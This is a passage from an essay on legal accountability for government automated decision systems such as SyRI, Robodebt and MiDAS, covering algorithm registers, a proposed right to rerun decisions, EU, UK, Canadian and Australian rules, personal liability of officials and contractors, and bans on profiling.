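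Algorithm registers are meant to reduce the need for such lawsuits. The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022. British government departments have had to publish records of their more significant tools since 2024, but a parliamentary committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. Journalists and lawyers can use a register to learn that a system exists, which is often the hardest thing to find out. But agencies write the entries themselves, and Amsterdam's entry on Smart Check still listed advantages two years after the pilot's results contradicted them. People also can't learn from a register whether a system has flagged them. The Dutch government announced each SyRI project in its official gazette, but the court did not consider that sufficient.

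Stewart proposes giving individuals a right to have adverse decisions rerun. They would have 30 days after a decision to request a test, and up to 50 attempts. If changing something that should not matter turned a refusal into an approval, the agency would have to justify the difference. If the agency had not kept the version of the system that made the decision, the law would presume in the citizen's favour. He expects a manageable number of requests, because Americans dispute their credit records at a rate of about 4% a year.

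The proposal is weakest for fraud systems, which treat claimants most harshly. Stewart accepts that fraudsters could use the test to learn how to avoid detection, so he would let only licensed representatives run it on these systems. Claimants would therefore depend on free expert help.

The case table supporting his proposal also contains some errors and doubtful classifications. It lists the challengers in SyRI as having had "full" access to evidence, although according to the judgment even the judges did not see the risk model. In the text, he says the challengers had access in three failed cases, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, but the table lists them as having had none. The table dates *Bauserman* to 2024, two years after the settlement was announced, though this may refer to a later step such as the court's approval. It also describes a $78 million award against IBM as a 2024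 settlement, but a court ordered IBM to pay and Indiana's Supreme Court upheld the award in 2019.

The errors change the numbers only a little. Stewart reports that challengers without access won 1 of 11 resolved cases. His table shows 1 of 14, and moving SyRI to this group makes it 2 of 15, or 13%. Challengers with access would still have won about 93% of their cases. But SyRI weakens the claim that people need evidence to win, because the system's secrecy was the main reason the state lost. In *Cahoo*, by contrast, the plaintiffs had the forms, the logic trees and years of access to the agency's records, and still could not hold the supervisors liable. Stewart recognises this second barrier, where the law offers no remedy even to people with good evidence.

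### Duties before an agency uses a system

Lawsuits usually come after the harm, so several governments require agencies to take precautions. But many of these rules have gaps that would have allowed the systems in the best-known scandals.

| Rules | Main requirement | Cover fixed rules like Robodebt's? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Fully automated decisions with serious effects only in limited cases, with safeguards | Yes | In force since 2018 |
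| EU AI Act | Testing, records and human oversight for high-risk systems | Mostly no | Duties for benefit systems postponed to December 2027 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Fully automated decisions generally allowed, with a right to human review | Yes | In force since February 2026 |
| Canada's directive | Published impact assessment, with stricter duties for riskier systems | Yes | In force, revised in 2025 |
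| Australia's privacy reform | Disclosure of automated decisions in privacy policies | Yes | Starts on 10 December 2026 |
| US federal guidance | Testing, impact assessment and appeals for high-impact AI | Mostly no | Agencies had to comply by April 2026 |

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects and is based solely on automated processing. A contract, the person's consent or a national law with suitable safeguards can create an exception. The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an agency can have an employee confirm each result.

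The EU's highest court narrowed a loophole in the rule on automated decisions in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA, which knew how the score was calculated, would have escaped the rule, and the bank could not have explained the calculation.

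The reasoning in *SCHUFA* could also apply to an agency whose staff almost always follow a risk score. It would be harder to apply where staff make a real assessment without seeing the score, as with DWP's model for advance payments. The ruling does not settle how often staff must disagree with the software before they are no longer drawing strongly on it. Before *SCHUFA*, the court in The Hague found that a SyRI risk report significantly affected a person's private life, but did not decide whether it broke Article 22. Stewart adds that *SCHUFA* did not give people a right to test the system.

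The EU AI Act of 2024 classes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits as high-risk. Developers of such systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Public bodies that use them must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to December 2027 for benefit systems and most other listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready. The delay gives agencies more time to prepare, but it also lets them keep running systems that nobody has assessed in this way.

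The Act's larger gap is that it does not cover software that only executes rules written by people. Robodebt's arithmetic and MiDAS's logic trees would probably fall outside it. A government could avoid the Act's duties by replacing a carefully tested model with a crude rule. The White House budget office issued guidance for American federal agencies in April 2025 that has a similar exclusion. It requires agencies to test high-impact AI, assess its effects, monitor it and offer people an appeal where appropriate, but agencies can waive requirements. It also applies only to the federal government, so it would not have covered Michigan's agency.

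Canada's directive avoids this gap by covering any technology that helps make an administrative decision, including simple rule-based systems. Federal departments have had to follow it since 2020. A department answers a questionnaire that gives the system an impact level from one to four, and publishes the result. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Requirements for explanation, outside review and training also get stricter at higher levels. But each department scores its own system. The directive is also an internal government policy, which is harder for a citizen to enforce than a statute. Departments had published only a few dozen assessments by 2025, which seems low for a government of that size.

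The UK has moved in the opposite direction from the EU. Its 2025 Act lifted the general restriction on fully automated decisions but kept stricter limits for those using sensitive data, such as health records. Agencies must tell people about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human review on request. A decision counts as fully automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so an agency should not be able to avoid these duties by having a clerk click "accept". The Act gives agencies more freedom to automate decisions in a citizen's favour, such as approving a simple claim. For refusals, the safeguards depend on people noticing the decision and objecting to it, and most people accused by MiDAS neither noticed nor objected in time.

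Australia's Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended a legal framework for automated government services and a body to monitor them. The government accepted both recommendations and began consulting the public on a framework in late 2024. In March 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, was still asking for such a law in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). The privacy reform that starts this month requires organisations, including federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they automate and what personal information they use. An alert reader would have learned from such a policy that Robodebt existed, but the reform would not have required the department to prove a debt.

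The Netherlands has a simpler precaution, the discrimination test. In four group sessions, a public body's staff look for points in their own procedures where people could fare worse because of their background. The state commission on discrimination, which developed the test, wants it to be compulsory, and parliament passed a motion calling for this. On 19 May 2026 the home affairs minister, Pieter Heerma, refused to make it compulsory. DutchNews.nl's *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push* (2026) gives his reasons: the test is too new, compulsion could weaken its effect, and some organisations already have their own version. About 40 public bodies had used the test in the previous six months. The ministry will spend more than €4.3 million by 2030 to encourage others to use it.

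Heerma has a point about compulsion, since staff who have to hold four meetings can easily fill in the forms without changing anything. But a voluntary test probably attracts the organisations that already take discrimination seriously, and the tax authority of 2013 might not have volunteered. The government could make the test compulsory only for bodies that can fine people or stop their income, and publish the results.

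### Should officials and contractors be personally liable?

Michigan and Australia both compensated victims with public money. In theory, having to pay should still make agencies more careful. In the earlier example, counting €2,000 of harm for each wrongful flag raised the threshold from 3% to 41%, and a duty to pay that amount in compensation would do the same. But many victims never claim. About 27% of the people whom Robodebt billed registered for the second settlement. At that rate, the expected compensation is €540 per wrongful flag, which raises the threshold to only 18%. Even that increase assumes that the officials who set the threshold care about compensation that may be paid ten years later from another department's budget.

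Personal liability would expose the people who make the choices to more of the consequences. The Robodebt referrals ended with two findings of corruption and no prosecutions, which Chaney called cold comfort for the families. The risk of paying damages might have encouraged more officials to ask why the proposal no longer mentioned the need for legislation.

Chaney also argues that Robodebt "did not happen because of a couple of bad actors", and blames a culture that put budgets before people. Punishing two officials for deception leaves the savings target in place. Officials who fear being sued may write less down, or demand so many approvals that useful systems never start. The appeal court in *Cahoo* had a reasonable concern about fairness, since managers should be able to know in advance what the law forbids.

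Personal liability is therefore easier to justify for lying to a minister or an ombudsman than for choosing a poor threshold. A government could extend this liability to more of the design by requiring a named official to sign a short statement before launch that gives the legal basis, the measured base rate and the expected number of wrongful flags. The official would be liable only for knowingly false statements. An honest official who had been misled would not be liable, but there would be a record of who supplied the figures.

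Contractors have a stronger case against being held liable when they build exactly what an agency orders. In Michigan, the agency wrote the logic trees and did not always follow CSG's better advice. But CSG also suggested changes that made the questionnaire harsher, and a company that gives such advice has helped design the system. Contractors often know more than their clients about how the software will behave, so they may be able to prevent errors at the lowest cost. If they were liable, they would charge more or buy insurance, and small firms might stop bidding. The extra cost could be worthwhile if liability reduced the incentive to leave testing out of a bid.

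Ordinary contract law does little for citizens, because the contractor's promises are to the government. When Indiana sued IBM over a failed attempt to automate welfare, the $78 million in damages went to the state, not to the people who had wrongly lost their benefits. A legislature could let citizens sue contractors directly for foreseeable harm, or require the agency to give them part of what it recovers.

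### Should governments ban some uses?

The Dutch state commission's final report, summarised by the news site NL Times, calls for an end to the profiling of citizens. A ban on profiling can be enforced without proving that a particular system has harmed anyone or asking a court to find the person responsible. Inspectors could also enforce a ban more easily than a duty to profile fairly, which requires them to argue about error rates.

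The main objection to a broad ban is that it would also stop systems that help people or spare honest claimants a check. The court in The Hague declined to condemn risk profiles in general. A ban would also be hard to define. The EU AI Act has banned some forms of "social scoring" since February 2025, including the use of people's behaviour in one area of life to treat them badly in an unrelated one, but an agency that uses benefit records to look for benefit fraud can argue that the areas are related. If a law banned trained models, an agency could go back to handwritten rules, which can also discriminate, as DUO's three-factor profile did without machine learning.

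Michigan's ban on fraud findings based only on discrepancies flagged by a computer is narrower, and it applies whatever technique the computer used. A similar law could forbid agencies from treating silence as proof of intent, or from stopping a person's income before an employee has looked for an innocent explanation. Officials could still use any software to search for errors, but they would need evidence before acting on a match.
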